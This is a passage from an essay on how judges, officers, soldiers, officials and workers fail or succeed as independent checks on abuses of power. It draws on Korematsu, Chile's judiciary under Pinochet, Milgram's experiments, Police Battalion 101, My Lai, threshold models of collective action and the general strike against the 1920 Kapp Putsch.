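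A single argument can also satisfy all four duties. In 1942 the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, from the West Coast and held them in camps without charge. The Census Bureau supplied counts of where they lived, and most West Coast newspapers supported the removal. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave. The government's claim of military necessity gave the judges a reason to defer, the soldiers a lawful mission, the officials a settled policy and the editors a patriotic cause. Racial prejudice also affected all four groups, and it is hard to say how much effect the argument would have had without it.

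### What 221 senior officers said they would do

Just Security also reports a survey of officers about a similar order. Between August 2020 and May 2021, 221 students at three of the five US war colleges, where most future generals and admirals study, answered an anonymous online questionnaire. They were mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels with about twenty years of service, and 74 percent were from the Army. Respondents were to imagine themselves as the senior military adviser and to assume that every order was lawful and that they were confident in their own assessment of it.

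In one scenario, national leaders decide that the military will intern all American citizens who come from "high-threat countries", and the Supreme Court rules this lawful. The officer believes that the policy will not reduce the threat and will open a dangerous rift between the military and society. About 43 percent of respondents said they were likely or very likely to resign, and another 19 percent put the chance at even. Other scenarios produced these shares of officers likely or very likely to resign:

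| Order | Likely or very likely to resign |
|---|---|
| Position the military behind one faction during civil unrest | 55% |
| Target the families of suspected terrorists in war zones | 52% |
| Work with foreign forces using interrogation that resembles torture | 39% |
| Fight an unnecessary war with unachievable aims | 36% |

The officers then said what else they would do if the civilian leader ignored their advice. About two thirds supported going around the chain of command, 35 percent would delay carrying out the order, and one in five would take active steps against it. Only about 15 percent were inclined to disobey openly and then resign publicly or wait for dismissal. Yet just over 87 percent agreed that a senior officer can disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise order and remain loyal to a higher good.

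These answers suggest that many officers do not think a court's approval settles what they should do. If so, the army would not automatically fail as a check once the judges had. But the survey had no comparison group that considered the same detentions without the ruling, so we cannot tell how much the court's approval weakened resistance. Respondents might have been far more willing to resign if the Supreme Court had ruled against the detentions.

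Fewer than one in five students replied. The true share at the three colleges who would have resigned over the detentions could therefore range from about 8 percent, if none of the others would have, to about 90 percent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but officers with strong views on dissent were probably more likely to reply. The colleges did not allow analysis by party or other personal characteristics, so the survey cannot be used to tell whether Republicans and Democrats would resist the same orders. The wording also removed most of the doubt that makes real decisions difficult, since officers rarely know that an order is both lawful and useless. Just Security concedes that there was no high-profile military resignation in protest during the first Trump administration, though two senior officers reportedly considered it.

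Even a sincere resignation may not stop the detentions. If each general independently had a 43 percent chance of resigning, a president would on average have to ask fewer than two to find one who would stay. A norm that every general shared would be a much greater obstacle, because the replacements would refuse as well.

Officers disagree about what their duty is. Some scholars, whom the political scientist Peter Feaver calls civilian supremacists, hold that elected leaders have a right to be wrong and that resigning in protest interferes with that right. Their worry is reasonable because, as Just Security notes, officers who feel free to resist lawful orders they consider immoral might also resist a transfer of power after an election they consider illegitimate.

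### Why Chile's judges failed together

Chile's judges shared a strong professional norm that led almost all of them to give way to the military regime. In September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president, and General Augusto Pinochet came to power. The military closed Congress, banned or shut down political parties and purged the state bureaucracy, but left the courts untouched. Hilbink's *Introduction* (2007) to her book on the Chilean judiciary reports that human rights lawyers filed more than 5,400 habeas corpus petitions between 1973 and 1983, and that the courts rejected all but ten. The Supreme Court also gave up its power to review the decisions of military tribunals.

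Chilean judges had behaved in much the same way under elected governments as they did under Pinochet, so fear of him does not fully explain their conduct. *Judges Beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship* (Hilbink 2007) traces the pattern to the nineteenth century, when the founders of the Chilean state assigned property and contracts to judges and public order to politicians. In 1936, the Supreme Court held that a president using emergency powers did not have to give a cause for a detention. That same year, an appeals court in Valparaíso ruled that detentions under a presidential state of siege lapsed once Congress reconvened, and the Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Judges learned that questioning the government on such matters was "political" and therefore unprofessional.

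Hilbink considers other explanations. Class loyalty does not fit well, since almost 80 percent of the judges she interviewed came from lower-middle-class or middle-class families. Most judges did not clearly approve of the regime, although a powerful group on the Supreme Court did. Many Chileans blamed legal positivism, the doctrine that judges should apply the text of a law whatever its results. Yet before the coup, judges had gone beyond the text to defend property against Allende and his reforming predecessor, Eduardo Frei. Ginsburg, in *Book Review of Judges Beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship*, calls this a one-way bias and agrees that positivism alone cannot explain it. The professional norm was neutrality, but in practice judges treated defending the traditional order as neutral and defending its opponents as political.

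The Supreme Court could enforce this understanding because it controlled the careers of the judges below it. It drew up the lists from which the government had to choose new justices, and it did the same for promotions to the appeals courts. From 1971 it also rated every judge each year by placing them on one of four lists, by anonymous vote and without giving reasons. Judges were dismissed after two consecutive years on the third list and removed immediately if placed on the fourth. Promotion incentives therefore reinforced the norm, but the judges' own superiors controlled those incentives, not the ruler.

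The lawyers who filed the petitions had also studied law in Chile, but their professional duty was to the prisoners. They resisted in the cases where judges deferred, which fits the idea that different duties make checks fail independently. The comparison is imperfect because these lawyers had chosen the work and, unlike the judges, did not depend on the Supreme Court for promotion.

The judges' shared norm removed most of the advantage of having many of them. Suppose a prisoner's family could petition twenty judges in turn, each with a 10 percent chance of ordering his release. If the judges decided independently, the chance that at least one would release him would be 88 percent. If they all followed the same norm and so always decided alike, the chance would still be 10 percent. A common specification, the document and training that set how an AI model should behave, could likewise make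 every copy of a model decide alike.

Uniformity can also be a strength. If Chile's judges had shared a norm of releasing anyone the government could not lawfully hold, nearly every petition with merit would have succeeded. Pinochet would then have had to purge the courts or openly defy them, either way losing the appearance of legality he gained by leaving them alone. Because a shared norm makes a profession's members act together, its effect depends on what it requires and whether it fits the abuse they face.

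### Training, peers and discipline

Judges in Spain worked under a similar hierarchy, but a few resisted. *The Origins of Positive Judicial Independence* (Hilbink, 2012) describes Justicia Democrática, a group of judges and prosecutors who opposed Francisco Franco's dictatorship in the early 1970s. Its members refused to prosecute people for exercising their rights, tried to prosecute police officers for abuses and secretly published four annual reports on the regime's violations of legal principle. The government transferred some of them to remote posts and suspended others without pay.

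Hilbink attributes the resistance of some Spanish judges mainly to a new idea that judges should protect citizens from the state. Spanish legal scholars who had trained in Germany, Italy and France brought this idea home, and an uncensored Catholic magazine, *Cuadernos para el Diálogo*, carried similar arguments to students and lawyers. Most judges still did as they were told, but the idea won over enough of them that a prisoner who needed only one sympathetic judge had a much better chance of finding one.

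In Chile, too, judges' behaviour changed after their training did. A Judicial Academy opened in 1996, and many of its early teachers were experts in human rights law. From about 2005, some younger judges began to challenge the jurisdiction of military courts and to demand action on inhumane prisons. Competition between parties cannot explain the timing, because Chile had decades of it before the coup and fifteen more years after 1990. But the same reforms also raised judges' starting salaries and created many new junior posts, which made promotion less necessary, so the evidence does not show what training alone would have achieved.

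Military training leaves similar gaps. Nearly a third of the war-college respondents said their professional military education had not taught them the ethical frameworks for lawful but immoral orders. Kiowa County Press' *Just follow orders or obey the law*, a survey of serving troops, found that reminding them of the law made them more willing to disobey. Recruits also arrive with views that compete with their training. Jim Golby, a former instructor at West Point, the US Army's academy, told Military Times for *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020) that in a polarised country he was not surprised that a minority of cadets had mixed views of professional norms. If soldiers, judges and officials all absorb the same partisan loyalties before they start work, those loyalties could cause them to fail together unless their separate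 training overcomes them.

Peers help most when the profession's leaders have no power over some of them. Justicia Democrática had contacts with similar groups of judges in France and Italy, and sympathetic clergy helped print and distribute its reports, which had readers at foreign newspapers and the Council of Europe. Chilean judges in the same period had reason to care mainly about the Supreme Court's opinion, so they gave one another little encouragement to differ from it.

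Discipline has to be outside the ruler's control, but that is not enough. Hilbink compares Chile with Germany, where the Ministry of Justice controlled judges' careers and the judges cooperated with Hitler. Chile had taken that power away from the government, but its judges also cooperated with a dictator. Dividing the power within the profession may help. One of Chile's later reforms allowed lower-court judges to take constitutional questions to a separate tribunal without first persuading the Supreme Court. Journalists in a free press have something similar, since an editor can dismiss a reporter but cannot stop a rival newspaper from hiring her.

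## Individual conscience and refusal

Members of one profession, with the same training and the same superiors, still differ in what they are willing to do. A few Spanish judges resisted Franco while most of their colleagues obeyed. Conscience here means the point at which a person will refuse an order, whatever the job requires. That point varies a good deal between people and comes from upbringing, religion, experience and temperament, over which a ruler has little control.

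Suppose an abuse needs thirty people, any of whom could stop it by refusing, and each refuses with probability 0.05. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. If they all had the same limit, so that either all or none would refuse, the chance would be 95 percent. An abuse that needs many people is therefore likely to involve someone who refuses, even if most would go along with it. But the calculation assumes that people decide independently and that nobody can replace a refuser, and neither assumption holds very well.

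### What people say they would refuse

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American troops and found that a reminder of the law made them more willing to disobey. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. Two of the researchers wrote in Asia Times that 9 percent said they would obey any order, 9 percent did not know and 2 percent had no comment.

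The troops differed more over which orders they would refuse. When the researchers asked them to describe an unlawful order in their own words, about a quarter answered in general terms, such as orders that were obviously criminal or unconstitutional, and 8 percent wrote about immoral orders. Just over 40 percent gave specific examples. The most common was harming civilians, at 26 percent, while 15 percent named others, such as torturing prisoners or harming US troops. More respondents relied on international law than on American law to recognise an illegal order, and one expected new laws to allow illegal orders. Soldiers who rely on international law would still have a reason to refuse after the courts and the legislature at home had given in.

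More troops recognised the duty in general than were willing to refuse a particular order. Only between a third and a half said they would disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Of those asked about the bombing first, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. If a few minutes' thought can make that much difference, many of these troops probably had no settled limit. Some may also have believed that such a bombing could be lawful. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, describes whether troops would actually disobey as "a murkier question".

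### How many refuse in practice

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, ran the best-known experiments on this question in 1961 and 1962. He recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. Each volunteer, as "teacher", read word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and was told to press a switch after every wrong answer. The thirty switches were labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he cried out, at 150 volts demanded to be let out, and eventually fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on.

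A group of psychiatrists predicted that fewer than 1 percent would reach the last switch, as W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority* recounts. In fact 25 of 40 did. Milgram also ran more than twenty variations, usually with 40 people in each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them and found that 43.6 percent of 740 participants went to 450 volts. The results for some of the variations were:

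| Variation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches while the volunteer reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, audible (the standard version) | 25 of 40 |
| Volunteer holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
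| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Refusal was much rarer than the psychiatrists expected, but more common than popular accounts suggest. In *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, Miller counts 324 refusers among 540 participants in sixteen variations of Milgram's experiment with explicit orders to shock a protesting learner. He complains that people who use Milgram to explain the Holocaust rarely mention the refusers.

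Milgram's variations also show how strongly people's choices depend on the situation they share. Haslam and colleagues' counts imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 between the choices of two strangers who face the same randomly chosen variation. By the formula for effective sample size, a crowd of such people, however large, is equivalent to at most about five independent people. Milgram picked variations that he expected to change obedience, so 0.2 may be too high for ordinary life, although a ruler can also pick the situation people face.

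Critics have raised serious doubts about the experiments. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went well beyond the four prompts in the published script, and many participants seem to have suspected that the shocks were fake. Both would make obedience look higher than it was, although a real commander would also be unlikely to stop after four prompts. Because the group in each variation was small, comparisons between any two variations are uncertain.

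Ethical objections prevented close replications of Milgram's obedience experiments for decades. Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, avoided them by stopping at 150 volts. More of Milgram's participants had refused at that point than at any other, and most of those who passed it went to the end. In Burger's study, published in 2009, 70 percent were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's participants. In a similar study published in 2017 by a Polish team led by Dariusz Doliński, 90 percent of participants gave the 150-volt shock, compared with 85 percent of Milgram's, according to Pacific Standard's *Our Ongoing Willingness to Obey Morally Objectionable Orders*. People apparently have not become much more willing to refuse since the 1960s, at least up to 150 volts.

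Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of about 500 men, most of them middle-aged conscripts from Hamburg. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, reconstructed its first massacre from the judicial interrogations of 210 former members. On 13 July 1942 the battalion had orders to round up about 1,800 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he explained this at dawn, and he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others then stepped out, bringing the total to about one man in forty.

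More dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for different work, some hung around the trucks looking busy, and some shot one or two people and could not go on. In *Ordinary Men*, his book on the battalion, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers. The others were enough to shoot some 1,500 people by dusk, and Browning concludes that Trapp's offer did not matter.

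The wording of the offer may partly explain why so few men accepted it. Their average age was 39, so many could have doubted that Trapp meant them, and they had only moments to decide. But when a sergeant repeated the offer to his own men later that day, nobody accepted. Browning's witnesses were suspects or former comrades of suspects, speaking some twenty years later, and they hardly mentioned antisemitism. Daniel Goldhagen, who used the same records, argued in 1996 that the men killed because they thought it was right. If so, Józefów is weaker evidence about people who obey against their conscience.

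### How one refusal leads to others

In the standard version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 37.5 percent of volunteers refused to go on. When two actors seated beside the volunteer refused, the share rose to 90 percent. If people decided independently, the actors' refusals would have made no difference. Actors who urged the volunteer to obey had much less effect. With them, 29 of 40 volunteers went to the end, four more than in the standard version.

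Burger ran a similar experiment and found no significant fall in obedience. He used one actor, who refused at 90 volts, before the learner had demanded release, while Milgram's two actors refused at 150 and 210 volts. Miller thinks these differences rule out a clear explanation. Perhaps one refuser is too few, or perhaps a refusal persuades only people who can already see what is wrong.

At Józefów, ten or twelve men stepped forward only after one man had done so and Trapp had protected him. The criminologist Eva Whitehead studied cases of troops who disobeyed illegal orders. She found, according to Asia Times, that once some troops disobey, others find the courage more easily, and that refusers are most effective when they act openly.

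Compliance can spread in the same way. Browning argues that many policemen shot because stepping out meant leaving the killing to their comrades and seeming to reproach them for it. Most refusers therefore said that they were too weak to kill, not that the killing was wrong. The excuse spared them some hostility, but it gave nobody else a reason to stop. Some of the American troops in the 2025 survey imagined equally indirect methods, such as creating a diversion or "becoming violently ill". Such methods are safer than open refusal but much less likely to spread, because others don't recognise them as refusals.

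Refusals are only partly independent of one another. In mass non-cooperation, the first person to refuse can lead others to do the same, but someone who could stop an abuse alone starts out among people who have not refused.

### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

A single refusal by someone in a position to interfere can matter a great deal. On 16 March 1968, soldiers from an American infantry company killed villagers in and around My Lai, in South Vietnam, without meeting any resistance. An Army inquiry counted at least 175 to 200 dead from the testimony of American witnesses, and Army criminal investigators estimated 347. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter overhead, and Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* reproduces the inquiry's account of what he did.

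At about nine o'clock Thompson saw wounded villagers, marked their positions with smoke and radioed for medical help. His radio reached only one other helicopter, whose crew had to relay his messages. He then landed beside a ditch full of bodies, where some people were still alive. He asked a sergeant about helping them, and the sergeant answered that the only way was to kill them. Thompson took this for a joke and flew off. His crew chief saw a sergeant firing into the ditch.

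Thompson again asked for help for the wounded, but the message that reached the ground commanders was about enemy equipment near the smoke. Captain Ernest Medina, the company commander, went to look for it and later admitted shooting a woman there.

Thompson next came upon 12 to 16 villagers in a bunker, mostly women and children, with American troops approaching. Instead of relying on the soldiers this time, he landed and, according to his door gunner, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers during the rescue. A lieutenant told him that only a hand grenade would get the villagers out. Thompson told the lieutenant to keep his men where they were, walked to the bunker and beckoned the villagers outside. His helicopter was too small, so he called in a gunship pilot, who flew them to safety in two or three trips. Thompson then went back to the ditch, where his crew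 found a slightly wounded boy, and took him to a hospital.

Shortly before noon Thompson reported the killings to his commander, and other airmen confirmed his account. His report led to a further order against unnecessary killing, but by then most of the victims were dead. Americans Who Tell the Truth credits the report with bringing about a cease-fire order, but the inquiry's timeline places two orders to stop before it. One platoon received the first at about 9.20, and Medina received the second between 10.30 and 10.45. Medina assumed that the second order came because the helicopter pilot had seen him shoot the woman, though the inquiry could not establish the reason. Thompson had certainly saved the people in the bunker and probably the boy. His report also contained an accusation that senior officers had to suppress, and they did so until outsiders learned of the massacre the following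 year.

Being an outsider cannot fully explain why Thompson acted. He belonged to a different unit from the soldiers on the ground, answered to different officers and was not letting down his own comrades. But an Army reporter and a photographer also came from outside the company and saw many of the killings, and the inquiry noted that they had less reason than the soldiers to fear retaliation. Neither reported the crimes, and the reporter wrote an article praising the operation.

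### What makes refusal possible

People are more likely to refuse when they understand what they are taking part in. Nearly all of Milgram's volunteers continued when another person pressed the switches, but fewer than a third did when they had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate. After Józefów, Battalion 101 more often forced Jews onto trains bound for the Treblinka death camp than shot them. Decades later, men who were still horrified by the shootings dismissed these deportations, saying they had only stood in the police cordon. A ruler can therefore avoid many refusals by dividing the work so that few people see the result.

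Refusers must also be able to bear the consequences. Browning notes that in hundreds of postwar trials no defendant documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had brought dire punishment. One refuser in Battalion 101 got extra guard duty and no promotion. A reserve lieutenant, who had asked for other duties the day before the massacre, explained that he had a prosperous business at home and did not need a police career. He later won promotion. But even he once led his men to a killing site when the orders came from the local Security Police and Trapp was not there to protect him. American soldiers risk a court martial both for obeying an unlawful order and for disobeying a lawful one. The law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, so in doubtful cases obeying is usually safer.

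The prospect of later punishment gives people a reason to refuse even if their conscience does not trouble them. Senator Elissa Slotkin said in 2025 that serving troops had told her they worried about being held liable for American strikes on boats in the Caribbean. Few members of Battalion 101 were punished, and punishment came late. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum records that four members stood trial in Poland soon after the war, for killing 78 Poles, and that Hamburg prosecutors did not investigate the battalion as a whole until 1962. Of fourteen men tried in 1967, only five received prison terms, which appeals later shortened. Trapp, whom Poland executed, had said, according to his driver, that Germans would need mercy if the killing of the Jews were ever avenged on earth. He still passed on the orders. A ruler who can promise pardons may remove this fear from everyone at once, so the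 threat is credible only if someone the ruler does not control is likely to gain the power to prosecute.

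## Rulers' dependence on the cooperation of many people

A ruler can usually punish or replace one person who refuses an order. Punishing or replacing the whole staff of a railway or tax office is much harder, and every government needs transport and taxes. In political theory, the consent theory of power holds that rulers depend in this way on the people they rule. If the theory is right, ordinary employees may be able to stop an abuse even after the army has complied.

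Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, made an early version of this argument in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he probably wrote in the early 1550s. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and dominates his subjects by using theirs. They could bring him down without fighting, by refusing to serve him. La Boétie thought they rarely do this because many of them would lose something if he fell. Five or six people close to the tyrant profit from his rule, six hundred profit under them, and the six hundred give posts to six thousand more.

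The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), was also surprised at how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that since "Force is always on the side of the governed", rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant people's belief that the government benefits them, that it has a right to rule, and that property rights deserve respect.

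In the twentieth century the American political scientist Gene Sharp, in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, and other works, turned this idea into a theory of how to resist a government. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can govern alone. A ruler needs other people's labour, skills, money and force.
2. People supply these things only while they obey.
3. People can refuse to obey, though refusing may cost them a great deal.
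4. Punishing those who refuse also takes obedient people, such as police officers and jailers.
5. So if enough people refuse for long enough, the ruler can no longer govern.

### Fear, social structure and small loyal forces

Rulers depend on people's cooperation even when those people obey out of fear, which is hardly consent. *Power in Nonviolence Theory*, in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, attributes to Sharp the argument that sanctions produce obedience only through fear of them, so people who are willing to suffer can still refuse. This is true, but refusing is very hard for someone who faces execution. Hume gives a better explanation. One man's strength reaches only a little way, so a tyrant who had no authority except through fear would frighten nobody. The rest of his power depends on our own opinion or on what we presume other people's opinion to be. Each police officer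 may obey because he expects the others to. His fear is then reasonable, but it would disappear if enough officers changed their minds together.

Other critics say that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects is too simple. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, notes that it leaves out structures such as capitalism, patriarchy and bureaucracy, though he defends the theory as a tool for activists. McGuinness (1993), in *Gene Sharp's theory of power*, uses relations between men and women to argue that some power does not rest on consent. These objections matter less for checks on power, which usually depend on whether particular employees will carry out a particular order. But they help explain why some employees, such as a clerk with no savings who needs her next pay packet, cannot afford to refuse orders they oppose.

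A ruler who needs very few people is a harder case for the theory. Suppose that revenue from an oil field funds the government, and ten thousand well-paid soldiers guard both. If everyone else stops working, the ruler loses little. Hume's answer was that even a Roman emperor, who could drive his subjects like "brute beasts", had to lead his guards by their opinion. The theory then still holds in general, but the number of people who matter falls from millions to thousands, and a ruler can afford to keep thousands happy. People whom the ruler wants to kill or expel are in an even worse position. At Józefów the Germans needed the cooperation of the policemen but not of the villagers. How many people a ruler needs, and for what, varies from case to case and cannot be predicted from the theory alone.

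### How one person's decision can stop a refusal from spreading

Even if a ruler needs thousands of people, each of them has to decide whether to refuse without being sure what the rest will do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a simple model of this decision. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she will join them. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Teachers with tenure, for example, should have lower thresholds for striking than teachers without it.

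Suppose a minister orders ten tax inspectors to ruin an opposition newspaper with false tax demands, and the work needs at least five of them. The two offices below are identical except for one inspector.

| Office | Thresholds of the ten inspectors | Number who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| South | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 |

In the north office, the inspector with a threshold of 0 refuses alone. The one with a threshold of 1 then joins him, and so on until all ten have refused. In the south office, a new mortgage has raised one inspector's threshold from 4 to 5. Four of her colleagues refuse, but she and another inspector each need to see five refusals first, so the remaining six carry out the order. The average threshold is 4.5 in the north office and 4.6 in the south, so a survey of the inspectors' attitudes would hardly distinguish them.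 A minister who knew the thresholds could get the order carried out in the north office by bribing one inspector.

In Granovetter's example, a crowd of 100 has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. Raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 cuts the number who riot from 100 to 1. In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and a share r has already acted, then F(r) will have acted by the next step. The spread stops where F(r) = r.

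Even among ten thousand officials, nobody refuses if each is waiting for one other person to refuse first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) contrast a group like this, whose members are eager to act together, with 100 people whose thresholds (the number of others who must act before they will) run from 0 to 99. The second group is much less willing on average, yet all of its members end up taking part. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25 in a group of 100. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people acted, but just above that figure nearly everyone did.

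Who works in an office also depends on chance. Granovetter calculates that if groups of 100 are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, either nobody or only one person acts in 51 percent of the groups. Ten separate offices of 100 would therefore all stall this early only about once in 840 attempts, provided that nothing influences all ten at once. A refusal is more likely to start somewhere when officials work in many separate groups.

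A refusal probably stalls less easily in reality than in the model, where nobody ever acts on impulse. Suppose each of the six obedient inspectors in the south office has a 5 percent chance on any day of refusing without waiting for the others. The chance that at least one does so within five working days is 79 percent, and once one refuses, all the others follow. A gap in the thresholds may therefore only delay a refusal. The delay could still be long enough for a ruler who needs only an afternoon, but a long campaign of persecution gives people more time to refuse.

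Timur Kuran, an economist, used thresholds to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In "Now Out of Never" (1991) he argued that people under a dictatorship hide their real opinions, so neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how close the country is to an uprising. In a survey he cites, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5 percent of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected such a revolution, while 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. Kuran's account fits these answers well but is hard to test, because if nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, a researcher can choose thresholds afterwards that fit almost any outcome.

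A union's secret ballot removes much of this uncertainty, and its strike fund lowers members' thresholds. In Granovetter's group of 100 people with an average threshold of 25, only about one person would act if the standard deviation were 10. But if all 100 stopped work on the same morning, almost none would have a reason to go back, since nearly everyone's threshold is below 60.

### How often mass nonviolent campaigns succeed

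The best-known evidence on whether mass refusal works comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. According to the Weatherhead Center's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, they collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent achieved their full aim within about a year of their peak, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

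Peace Magazine attributes the success of nonviolent campaigns to their size. More people will join a campaign if they are unlikely to be hurt, and soldiers are less willing to shoot unarmed people. Members of the security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about a third of the successful violent ones. This supports Sharp's point that repression also depends on obedience, but it is uncertain whether the defections led to success or followed from it. Soldiers may change sides because they see that the government is about to fall, in which case their defection is partly a result of the campaign's success.

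The comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns has weaknesses too. Organisers may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has already failed or has no chance. Violent campaigns would then succeed less often even if violence made no difference. Small nonviolent campaigns that a government crushed early are also less likely to appear in the records. Alexei Anisin, another political scientist, argued in 2020 that the data omit a number of campaigns and that many supposedly nonviolent ones involved riots. Organisers' choice of method is less of a problem for the finding that large campaigns do better than small ones, though people also tend to join a campaign that looks likely to win.

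Success has since become rarer. According to Peace Magazine, under 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. Greater brutality seems unlikely to be the main reason. Peace Science Digest reports that 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, up from 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. It also reports, however, that mass killings of their members have become less frequent. Chenoweth puts more weight on governments' political skill. Her list of their methods, summarised in Waging Nonviolence (2017), includes securing the loyalty of elites and infiltrating opposition movements to divide them.

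Changes in the movements themselves also matter. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth calculates that the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent in the 2010s. Chenoweth also thinks recent movements rely too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes. The consent theory predicts that this would weaken them, because people who march on Sunday and return to work on Monday express their views without withholding anything the government needs.

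### The Kapp Putsch of 1920

In March 1920, German workers and officials withheld much of the cooperation that the leaders of a coup needed to govern. The government had begun to disband the Freikorps, paramilitary units made up largely of former soldiers, because the Treaty of Versailles limited the size of the army. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, demanded that the government stop disbanding them, then ordered a Freikorps unit, the Ehrhardt Brigade, to march on the capital. That night the defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked his generals to resist, and nearly all of them refused. Most ministers fled, eventually to Stuttgart. On the morning of 13 March, about 5,000 soldiers occupied the government district, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia, proclaimed himself chancellor.

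The army had failed to protect the government, so the outcome depended on people without weapons. One of them was Arnold Brecht, a Chancellery official who described the night in his memoirs (Brecht, 1966, *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*). Before the soldiers arrived, he collected the Chancellery's metal stamps and put them in his overcoat, because he remembered how bare the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without one. When one of Kapp's men asked whether he would work for the new chancellor, he replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, the constitutional one, and walked out with the stamps. Most of the state secretaries, the senior permanent officials in the ministries, also refused to serve Kapp.

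Kapp asked the Reichsbank, the central bank, for ten million marks. The bank turned him down because the request lacked an authorised signature, which the undersecretaries had all refused to give. Kapp then signed it himself, but the cashier would not accept his signature. The bank's refusal therefore depended in part on the undersecretaries' refusal. If one of them had signed, the cashier would have lost his best reason for withholding the money.

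The unions withheld far more cooperation. Schneider's German history of the strike, *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021), gives the order in which they joined. The Social Democratic ministers called for a general strike on the morning of 13 March, and the main union federation, under Carl Legien, and the federation of white-collar staff backed them that afternoon. The Communists detested the government and at first refused to help it, but they joined on 14 March. The Christian unions followed on 15 March and the civil servants' federation on 16 March, though many of their members had already stopped work. About 12 million people took part. Trains, trams, post and telephone exchanges stopped, newspapers did not appear, and factories and government offices closed. German History in Documents and Images records that the strike also cut off electricity, gas and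 water in Berlin.

Kapp tried to win the unions over by offering them places in his government. Legien refused, and Kapp then threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution. Freikorps soldiers fired on strikers and demonstrators in several towns, but the strike went on. Strikers outnumbered the soldiers of the Ehrhardt Brigade by about 2,400 to one. The soldiers could occupy a ministry or a telephone exchange, but they could not do the work of the people who had left it. Kapp had no reliable way to send orders, announce decrees, move supplies or pay his troops, and army units in Berlin had to communicate by courier. He gave up on 17 March. Lüttwitz held on a little longer, until his own commanders deserted him.

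Brecht gave equal credit to the workers, the loyalty of most state secretaries and the shallowness of the putsch itself. He had been an official himself and may have overrated the officials' part. Many senior officials sympathised with Kapp and were waiting to see who would win, and in the eastern provinces a considerable number went over to him. Prussia later removed 88 district administrators for their readiness to follow the putschists. The strike probably did more damage to the putsch than the officials' refusal to cooperate, because it closed many offices whatever their heads thought. But in only five days the two reinforced each other too closely for anyone to measure their effects separately.

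The officials and the workers resisted Kapp for different reasons. The officials refused because he had no legal title to the chancellorship. Many workers hoped to save the gains of the 1918 revolution, or to win those it had not delivered. An argument that Kapp's government was lawful might have won over officials without moving the workers, and his offer of posts to union leaders gave the officials no reason to obey him. The generals' reluctance to fire on fellow soldiers did not affect either group, so the army's failure did little to make the ministries or the unions fail too.

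### What a strike needs in order to work

Brecht could obstruct Kapp on his own by walking out with the stamps, but a single Berlin tram driver who stayed at home would not have stopped anything. Unions work as a check only when many people act together, and even then only under certain conditions.

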